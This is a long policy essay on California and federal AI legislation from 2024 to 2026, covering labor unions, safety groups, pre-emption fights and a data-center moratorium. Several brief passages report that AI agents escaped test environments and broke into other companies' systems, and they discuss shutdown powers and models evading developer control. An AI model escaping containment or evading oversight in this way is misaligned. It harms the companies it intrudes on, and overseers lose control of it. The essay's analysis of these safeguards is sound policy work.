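SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, took no part while the bill was in the legislature. On September 9, when the bill was on Newsom's desk, the union wrote to urge him to sign it. Garrison Lovely published the letter in The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). The union described the disasters the bill was meant to prevent, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and then said that people had already made pornographic deepfakes of its members and stolen their likenesses. It concluded that lawmakers had a duty to protect "our members and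 the public", and called the bill "a measured first step".

Performers had seen developers release tools with an obvious potential for abuse and leave other people to deal with the results, so they had reason to doubt that the same industry would be more careful with stronger models. The argument does more to show how the companies behave than to establish the risk, since a fake video of an actress is no evidence that a chatbot can help someone make a weapon.

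More than 180 artists, most of them from Hollywood, also signed a letter thanking Newsom for two new laws on digital replicas. They wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone", according to The Verge. A letter hosted by the National Association of Voice Actors, NAVA (2024), asked him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which makes developers disclose information about their training data. That letter combined a safety demand with one from the copyright campaigns.

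After the bill failed, its three sponsors listed their union supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Besides SAG-AFTRA, they named the Service Employees International Union (nearly two million members), the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions (the state's branch of the AFL-CIO). They did not name the Teamsters, the Communications Workers or the California Nurses Association, all of which were prominent in the fight over workplace bills two years later. The list may be incomplete, but those three unions at least did not make the bill a priority.

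The bill also included plans for a public computing center called CalCompute, and representatives of affected workers' unions would have been among the 14 people designing it. But none of the nine seats on the board that would have overseen frontier models was reserved for labor. The seats were for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, academics, industry and open-source representatives, and two people chosen by a Senate committee.

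Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters opposing the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard to defeat it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Several prominent Democrats, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

### The first veto

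Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and so would have applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

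Senator Wiener complained that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point, because if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to cover more models, while Newsom's worry about basic functions is a reason to regulate less. The California Chamber of Commerce told its members that the bill "threatened to shut down the AI economy" and that the Chamber had helped secure the veto (CalChamber, 2024).

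Earlier that month, Newsom had signed the two laws on digital replicas at SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles headquarters. According to the union's announcement, one requires a performer's informed consent and the other protects the likenesses of dead performers. The union had asked for these laws to protect performers, but the bill it had supported on the public's behalf did not become law.

### One signature and one veto in 2025

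A year later the result was reversed. Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's second attempt at a law on frontier models, on September 29, 2025. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which the state labor federation had backed. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, pointed out the contrast to its clients.

SB 53 is a much lighter law than SB 1047 would have been. It requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but not to build in a way to shut models down, hire an auditor or hold back a dangerous model. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. Anthropic endorsed the resulting bill. According to Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in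 *Trust but Verify*, the state trusts the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own precautions, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 dealt with algorithmic management. The labor federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, summed up its purpose as "Bosses should have souls". According to BenefitsPRO (2025), McNerney counted more than 550 products on the market for monitoring and managing workers, some of which had led employers to fire people by mistake.

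| | SB 53, signed | SB 7, vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Any employer in the state using software for such decisions |
| **Harm named** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons, a crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control | Mistaken or biased discipline and dismissal, punishment for union activity, software that infers a worker's religion |
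| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and test results; report serious incidents | Human review backed by other evidence; written notices; access once a year to 12 months of one's own data |
| **Who enforces** | Attorney General | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| **Penalty** | Up to $1 million per violation | $500 per violation |

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is far larger than SB 7's, but it is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the largest developers SB 53 covers, which each take in at least $500 million. They also had most of the required documents already, because the leading companies had been publishing safety policies since 2023. SB 7's cost would have grown with the number of workers. An employer that failed to tell 300 workers about its evaluation software could have owed $150,000, if each missing notice counted as a violation. Neither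 bill gave the person harmed a general right to sue. Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025) points out that workers would have depended on public officials to enforce SB 7.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2025) anticipated the charge that SB 7 was too broad. Its letter to Newsom, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation published, said the bill didn't ban automated systems at work and only "sets parameters" on them. Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, objecting to its "overly broad restrictions" (quoted by Ogletree Deakins) and to its requirement that "any business using even the most innocuous tools" send notices (quoted by Mondaq). He also wanted to see first how well the state's new regulations on automated decisions worked. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that he said forthcoming privacy rules partially covered the problem but didn't explain which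 parts.

### Unions return in 2026

Labor leaders gathered in Sacramento in early 2026 and warned that their support for Newsom, who is expected to run for president in 2028, depended on what he did about AI (Walters, *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance*). The state labor federation called AI the biggest existential threat to working Americans. It used the safety community's word, "existential," but the danger it described was employers using AI to watch workers, set their pay and replace them.

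Newsom first responded with an executive order, signed on May 21. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) describes it as a plan to confront AI's economic effects. Agencies were to study severance standards, worker ownership, training, insurance for displaced workers, and "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in the economy's assets, according to Insurance Journal's *Gov. Newsom Issues Executive Order to Prep Workers, Businesses for AI Disruption* (2026). The order put no limits on employers' use of AI. Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) describes it as anticipating the effects on jobs rather than regulating AI systems directly.

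Gonzalez welcomed its recognition of collective bargaining but rejected the assumption behind it. "Catastrophic job loss from AI is not inevitable, it's a political choice," she said, and pointed out that Newsom had blocked the safeguards unions had already asked for.

On September 30, the last day for decisions on the year's bills, he signed most of what they wanted. The unions had pressed for nine AI bills and won seven, as Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed four laws it had sponsored itself:

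- SB 947, McNerney's successor to SB 7, on discipline and dismissal;
- SB 951, which gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and orders a state study of AI's effect on hiring;
- AB 1331, which bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms;
- AB 1883, which bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions or collecting data from their brains and nerves.

Other new laws keep AI from replacing teachers in public schools and faculty at the California State University, and leave clinical decisions to licensed professionals.

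SB 947 is the most important of these bills for algorithmic management. An employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire anyone. If it relies "primarily" on software, a person has to corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the worker's file. The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it used AI, describe the data and name someone who can explain the decision (Bot Mutiny, *California bans AI-only firing decisions with No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026, relaying CNBC's account). Requiring other evidence could help with the problem Doctorow describes with overworked radiologists. A manager told to approve 50 dismissals an hour would accept the software's scores, but she couldn't work that fast if she had to find a second reason for each. A determined employer could probably still collect enough information on any worker to justify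 a dismissal.

The unions gave some ground to get these laws. The May version of SB 951 would have required 90 days' notice before AI-driven layoffs that affected at least 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The federation's own summary of the signed law mentions only more information. Apart from the rule on emotions and neural data, the surveillance ban covers only bathrooms. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, celebrated the package but conceded that these were among the only such protections in the country.

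### Safety rules in the autumn of 2026

On September 9, three weeks before he signed the labor laws, Newsom signed two laws on auditing AI. SB 813, also by McNerney, creates a process for the state to designate independent organizations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them as another set of rules specific to California.

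These laws could also help unions, because they define an audit as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, which now includes the workplace rules. But as far as its published summaries show, SB 947 doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, so a registered auditor may never examine a system used to fire people unless the employer asks.

That summer, AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other companies' systems, which pushed Newsom back toward the kind of law he had vetoed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) sets out recommendations for state-written baseline standards, independent testing from training through release, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under these recommendations, officials could also cap recursive self-improvement,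 in which AI models design their own successors without human input.

SB 1047 included outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and the new plan goes further by letting the state order a shutdown. The plan would need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide how much of it becomes law. None of the four experts on technology and its governance who advised on the plan represents a union. Congress may override some of these state laws before they take full effect.

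### Who supported whose laws

Unions supported the safety bills more than safety organizations supported the workplace bills. Unions signed letters for SB 1047, which would not have regulated the use of software to manage workers. The sponsors that the labor federation lists for the workplace laws of 2026 are all unions, and safety organizations were not prominent in the campaign for them. Some safety groups may have signed letters for SB 7 or its successors, but no major one seems to have campaigned hard enough to get a governor's attention.

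The imbalance doesn't prove that safety groups care less about workers. Writing to the governor in the last weeks of a fight took SAG-AFTRA little effort, and the union could speak for 160,000 members, including film stars. A small safety nonprofit has few members whose votes a governor needs, so its letter for SB 7 would have mattered less. It also had less reason to write one, because a rule on dismissals does not reduce the chance of losing control of a model. Still, a safety campaigner who wanted the unions' help again might have thought the letter worth writing.

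### What decided the outcomes

The number of businesses affected best explains why Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7 in 2025. SB 53 puts duties on a handful of very large developers, while SB 7 would have covered warehouses, hospitals, restaurants and any other business that bought the software. But the number of businesses doesn't explain his decisions in the other years. He vetoed SB 1047, which also covered only a few companies, and signed SB 947, which covers roughly the same employers as SB 7.

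Company opposition seems to have affected what the laws contained more than whether they passed. SB 53 became law after lobbying stripped it of the duties that developers had most objected to in SB 1047. In 2026, lobbying against the workplace bills failed, though Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO said that companies had spent millions of dollars to defeat them.

Newsom's stated reasons explain his decisions on the workplace bills fairly well. He had complained about notices for innocuous tools, and SB 947 requires notice to a worker after software has played a main part in disciplining them. His reasons explain his decisions on the safety bills poorly. He vetoed SB 1047, saying it singled out large, expensive models, then signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test that leaves even fewer companies with the full set of duties. Cost is a better explanation, since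 SB 53 requires reports from developers, while SB 1047 would have made them liable.

The remaining explanation is politics. By September 2026 Newsom was visiting South Carolina, the first state to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary, and the unions had publicly told him what they wanted in return for their support. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he signed the labor bills a day after President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and praised what Trump called a "morally binding" agreement on safety. The unions' pressure and the redrafting of the bills came in the same year, so their effects are hard to separate. My best reading is that the unions' threat got them seven laws out of nine, but the text still mattered, because he did not sign the two health care bills.

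### How the whistleblower clause works

SB 1047's whistleblower protections served both camps. Unions have long fought employers who punish workers for speaking up, and safety researchers need people inside the companies to speak up because outsiders can't see most of the evidence. In June 2024, a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", arguing that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Two former OpenAI employees who had gone public with their concerns, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, supported the bill.

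Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that an employer has broken the law, but building a dangerous frontier model may be legal. SB 1047 would have protected an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if her employer was complying with every law and even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

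Suppose an engineer finds test results showing that a model gives detailed help with a biological weapon, and her manager shelves them. Under SB 1047, she could have taken them to the Attorney General or to the Labor Commissioner, who handles complaints about unpaid wages. The company could not have used a confidentiality agreement to stop her or punished her for reporting them. If it fired her, she could have asked a court for a quick order to protect her during the case. She could also have reported the results anonymously inside the company, which would have had to update her monthly on its investigation and pass the complaint to directors at least every three months.

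SB 53 kept a narrower version of this protection. It covers an employee who reports a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps her because employers can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal.

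But the clause covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A salesperson who came across the same test results would have to rely on general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and outside testers do a good deal of that work.

Neither version gave employees any say over the model itself. An engineer who reports a danger may keep her job, but the company still decides whether to release the model. Unionized workers could at least try to bargain over that decision, as the actors did over replicas, but few people who build frontier models have a union.

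## The fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

Congress can pre-empt the state laws that Newsom signed. Pre-emption usually replaces state rules with a federal one, but in 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years with almost nothing to replace them. Unions and AI safety groups both opposed the attempt.

AI companies argued that they sell a model in all fifty states at once and should not have to meet fifty definitions of a safety test. This is a good argument for pre-empting state rules on how a company trains a frontier model, which it does in one place for the whole country. It is a much weaker argument for pre-empting a rule on how a warehouse in Fresno fires people, because the warehouse already follows California's labor law on everything else.

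### What each group stood to lose

The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Criminal penalties and general laws that treat AI like anything else would have stayed in force. The phrase "automated decision systems" mattered most to unions because it covers ordinary software that ranks job applicants and sets warehouse quotas. In its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, the AFL-CIO called the provision "particularly reckless" and said it would strip communities of the ability to protect workers and the public.

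The moratorium would have lasted until 2035, so it would also have covered laws states passed later. The table compares it with a narrower bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) drafted in June 2026.

| State laws | Main supporters | Under the 2025 moratorium | Under the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that disciplines or dismisses workers (California's SB 947) | Unions | Unenforceable | Survive as laws on use |
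| Chatbots and children (California's SB 243) | Parents and child-safety groups | Mostly unenforceable | Probably survive |
| Copies of voices and faces (Tennessee's ELVIS Act) | Musicians and actors | Probably unenforceable | Probably survive |
| Summaries of training data (California's AB 2013) | Authors and artists | Unenforceable | Lapse for three years |
| Frontier safety (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315) | Safety groups | Unenforceable | Give way to federal rules for three years |

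Every group stood to lose something from the moratorium, so they could oppose it together without agreeing on which danger was worst. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about biological weapons could sign the same letter.

### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps out of such bills anything that is not mainly about federal money, and a ban on state AI laws plainly isn't. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee therefore made the ban a condition of receiving money from a federal broadband program. A state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money, which would have been easier for California than for a poor rural state.

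On June 18 a group of unions wrote to every senator. The signatories included unions representing teachers, musicians, flight attendants and government workers, according to TTD, the AFL-CIO's department for transportation unions. The unions called the states "our last line of defense" as long as Congress failed to regulate AI.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was probably the decisive senator. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect singers from AI copies of their voices. At the end of June she made a deal with Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on children and likenesses. She abandoned the deal a day later and moved to strike the whole provision. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

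That margin makes the opposition look larger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost the fight to keep it, and Republicans proposed the same idea again within five months.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, supporters of federal pre-emption tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. In a letter, Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged his party's senators to oppose the defense bill and noted that Trump had endorsed the AI provision (Senator Markey's office, 2025). On the union side, Shuler (2025) told members of Congress that pre-emption would bring most states' work on AI to a "screeching halt" and remove existing protections. She asked them to oppose any pre-emption.

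Congress left the provision out, and in December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the department has to persuade a judge each time, though the prospect of a federal lawsuit may make a small state hesitate. In March 2026 Trump sent Congress another pre-emption proposal, which Democrats received coolly (Whitford, 2026).

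State law matters to unions because they can't bargain for most workers. Only about 6 percent of U.S. private-sector employees belong to a union, and the rest have no contract that could limit algorithmic management. When Shuler went to Sacramento to press for state AI laws, she brought labor leaders from Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. Unions are especially weak in Georgia and North Carolina, so a state law there would cover many workers who have no union.

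### A labor letter with safety signatures

In the spring of 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two smaller groups, We Build Progress and Workshop, sent Congress the letter that the Future of Life Institute later signed. They wanted a federal law centered on workers' rights and livelihoods, because some states were doing nothing. They also wanted that law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could always go further. They urged House Democrats' new commission on AI to listen to members of Congress who knew about labor.

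They argued that states should stay free to regulate AI because a fixed federal framework would soon be out of date as AI and the economy changed, leaving workers with no protection against new tools. Safety researchers have the same worry about frontier models, and better numbers to support it. If the pace that METR measured held for three years, which is far from certain, the tasks that AI models can handle would double in length ten times, becoming about a thousand times longer.

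Two safety organizations, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, were among the letter's 40 original signatories, alongside the Writers Guild of America West and the voice actors' association. The Future of Life Institute and the charity Oxfam America had joined by May 7. The letter covers discrimination, surveillance, privacy and economic insecurity, but not loss of control, biological weapons or frontier models. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA had signed a safety text that did little for its own members, and the safety groups likewise signed a letter focused on other groups' concerns.

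It was an easy favor, since the letter committed them to nothing they disliked. The signatories' polling evidence also only partly supports their demands, because respondents who want AI regulated may not have been thinking of scheduling software. In the surveys they cite, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep existing rules on AI security, and smaller majorities wanted new rules to protect society.

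### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it included federal rules. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), nearly matches the one in California's SB 53. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the largest developers would also face an audit twice a year.

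The federal draft went beyond California's SB 53 in its audits and in its maximum penalty, which was $1 million per day instead of per violation. A company that broke one rule for 30 days could owe up to $30 million under the federal draft, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53.

In return, the states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Laws on the use or deployment of AI would stand. Trahan's office said that California's law on training-data summaries would be pre-empted, as would part of its law on watermarking AI content. It described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards that replaced them.

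On paper, the draft took much more from the safety side than from the unions, yet the unions rejected it more flatly. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union, echoing the AFL-CIO, answered "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. Two weeks later, more than 130 organizations, including the Service Employees International Union, asked the leaders of both parties to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Demand Progress, the campaign group that organized them, described the draft as a federal ban on state regulation of AI.

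That overstates the text, but the unions had reasons to distrust the line between development and use. Suppose a state requires companies that sell hiring software to test it for racial bias before the sale. The state would call this a law on use, because it protects applicants. The seller's lawyers would say that testing is part of development, and they might win. If they did, the state could still punish an employer for a biased decision, but it could no longer act against the company that built the tool and knows how it works. Losing the training-data summaries would also hurt the unions' creative members.

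Safety groups had a different complaint. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" because it turned today's state laws into a ceiling. His group had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control, but objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Carson's position is close to the unions', while a stronger bill could satisfy Steinhauser.

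The House Democrats' AI commission said on the day the draft came out that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, promised a rival framework by the end of the year, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, wanted pre-emption but preferred to get it through a different committee.

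### A narrower bill and Anthropic's draft

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also override the state frontier laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats considered the bill a nonstarter for that reason. By October, though, safety advocates were using it as the benchmark for other bills.

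On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its chief executive, Amodei, had argued against the ten-year moratorium in the New York Times in June 2025 and asked for a national transparency standard instead, so a federal bill from Anthropic was expected, but this one was surprisingly weak. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Evaluators would register with the department but need no license, and the companies they checked could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

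Hardly anyone in the safety community defended the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed to its instructions for judges. A court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

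Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the bill's pre-emption mostly similar to that in the FRONTIER Act. One important addition would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that stopping a dangerous model would probably become harder than it is under existing law. The clause would forbid state laws like the emergency shutdown power that Newsom's advisers recommended in November.

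Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had already published into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. He said the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer popular in the safety community, still objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so Anthropic seemed content with terms he considered unacceptable.

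### What one side could trade

The dispute over Anthropic's draft was mostly among people who care about frontier models, and much of it concerned what federal rules should come in return for pre-emption. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, which overrides the same state frontier laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that anyone who pre-empts many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve. For people who hold this view, the exchange can be a good one, because a federal agency that could stop a dangerous model anywhere in the country would do more against loss of control than laws in three states.

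Unions gain nothing from accepting pre-emption in exchange for federal audits of frontier models, because those audits put no limits on employers. Shuler opposes every form of pre-emption, and given her members' interests she is right to be wary, even though the 2026 drafts would have left most workplace laws standing. Courts might read "development" broadly, and Republicans whose votes a bill needs may ask it to pre-empt more than frontier laws. Once safety groups had their federal law, they would also have less reason to help unions fight the next pre-emption bill, which could be closer to the moratorium.

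None of the safety groups in this fight seems to have offered to give up workplace laws, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Future of Life Institute all signed the demand for a floor. But the demand has a drawback for them that it doesn't have for unions, because a frontier bill with no pre-emption at all will attract few Republicans. The safety groups think a catastrophe could come within years, and the more urgent they think the danger is, the more tempting a deal becomes.

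### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, so a new blanket moratorium is unlikely, and the debate is now about what a federal law should contain. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan wrote on December 1 that she was updating the FRONTIER Act. The bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, require developers to report near misses, and let the government pause a model whose developer had not dealt with a catastrophic risk. These provisions are close to what safety groups found missing from Anthropic's draft.

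Other Democrats have rival plans. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, two House members who dislike the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption, want a standard-setting agency and an "emergency switch" to shut models down. Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that calls for constant oversight of frontier models and does not mention pre-emption. Other Democratic proposals cover consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

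Any of these bills would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, responded to Cantwell that there would be no compromise without pre-emption of state frontier laws. A deal will probably require that concession, which many safety advocates could accept and unions could survive if the bill defined frontier laws narrowly. Anthropic's drafters exempted child-safety and civil-rights laws. An equally explicit exemption for labor law would require no sacrifice from the safety side and would remove most of the unions' reason to fear a deal. Meanwhile, the state laws remain in force unless the Justice Department defeats them in court.

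## The data center moratorium that split the unions

Unions united against federal pre-emption, but in 2026 they split over a bill from two of their closest allies in Congress. In March, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, proposed a temporary moratorium on building data centers, the large computing facilities that AI needs. Construction unions had so much work on those sites that they were rushing to recruit apprentices, and they campaigned against the moratorium alongside the technology companies.

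### One building, several grievances

People who live near data centers mostly object to their local effects. Data centers use a lot of electricity, and often water for cooling. One that Meta is building in Louisiana will use three times as much power as New Orleans, according to the findings in Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Residents also complain about noise, generator exhaust and tax breaks that officials negotiate in secret.

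Many workers object to how data centers will be used, because they expect the software to monitor or replace them. People who fear losing control of AI care about the quantity of computing, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of it. Fewer data centers should therefore mean slower progress.

A data center is also much easier to fight than a model. It needs permits, and the council members who grant them have to face their neighbors. Workers Vanguard's *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), from a Trotskyist newspaper, argues that people see opposing data centers as one of the few ways to act against AI itself. About seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area, according to a Gallup poll that Mills Rodrigo (2026) cites in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*

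These groups can agree on a ban without agreeing on what should replace it. A resident might be content if the company built its data center in another county and paid for its own power. That would not address the concerns of an office worker whose employer rents the software, or of a researcher who thinks the model is dangerous.

### What the bill would do

The Sanders bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The 1.4-gigawatt campus that OpenAI and Oracle plan in Saline Township, Michigan, is 70 times that threshold. Construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed", so crews would also have to stop work on half-finished sites.

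The ban has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met these conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the companies' wealth. Sanders's plan for public ownership of AI shares would be one way to do the latter.
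- New centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, get no subsidies, need the consent of the communities they affect, and create union jobs.

No law could easily guarantee that AI displaces nobody, so a strict reading of the conditions for lifting the moratorium would keep it in place for a very long time. But any later Congress could repeal it without meeting those conditions, so they mainly express what the sponsors want.

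The bill relies about equally on safety arguments and claims on workers' behalf. Its first finding cites ten people, nearly all executives. Six predict that machines will take people's jobs, and only one, Geoffrey Hinton, gives odds that AI will wipe out humanity. The second finding is almost entirely about safety and includes the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Neither finding quotes a worker or a union. Many left-wing writers treat the industry's warnings as a sales pitch, but Sanders uses them as evidence against the industry.

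Sanders's office announced the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. Her summary, in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaces "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". She also spoke of "existential harm", but her examples were immigration surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills. The Associated Press judged from the start that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS News, 2026).

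### Sanders asks the companies to stop

On August 10, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments, Sanders sent the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a letter asking for a pause (Sanders, 2026). He argued that the companies were losing control of their models. He also warned that somebody had just used AI to create new viruses, which in the wrong hands could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. He did not mention jobs, wages or electricity in the letter.

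Sanders also held the companies to their own promises. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its ability to build bigger models got ahead of its safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI both promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk without adequate safeguards. This is the best part of the letter, but the promises are weak because each company decides for itself whether it has reached the point where it must stop.

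Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence followed on September 3, the day OpenAI released its model Astra, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In less than six months, the best-known socialist in American politics had gone from legislation covering jobs, bills and safety to a letter about safety alone.

### The unions that build data centers

Mills Rodrigo writes that data center construction spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and totaled more than $133 billion over two years. Without data centers, private nonresidential construction in June would have been down nearly 8 percent from a year earlier. Construction workers depend on their union to find them the next project, and many go on unemployment when there isn't one.

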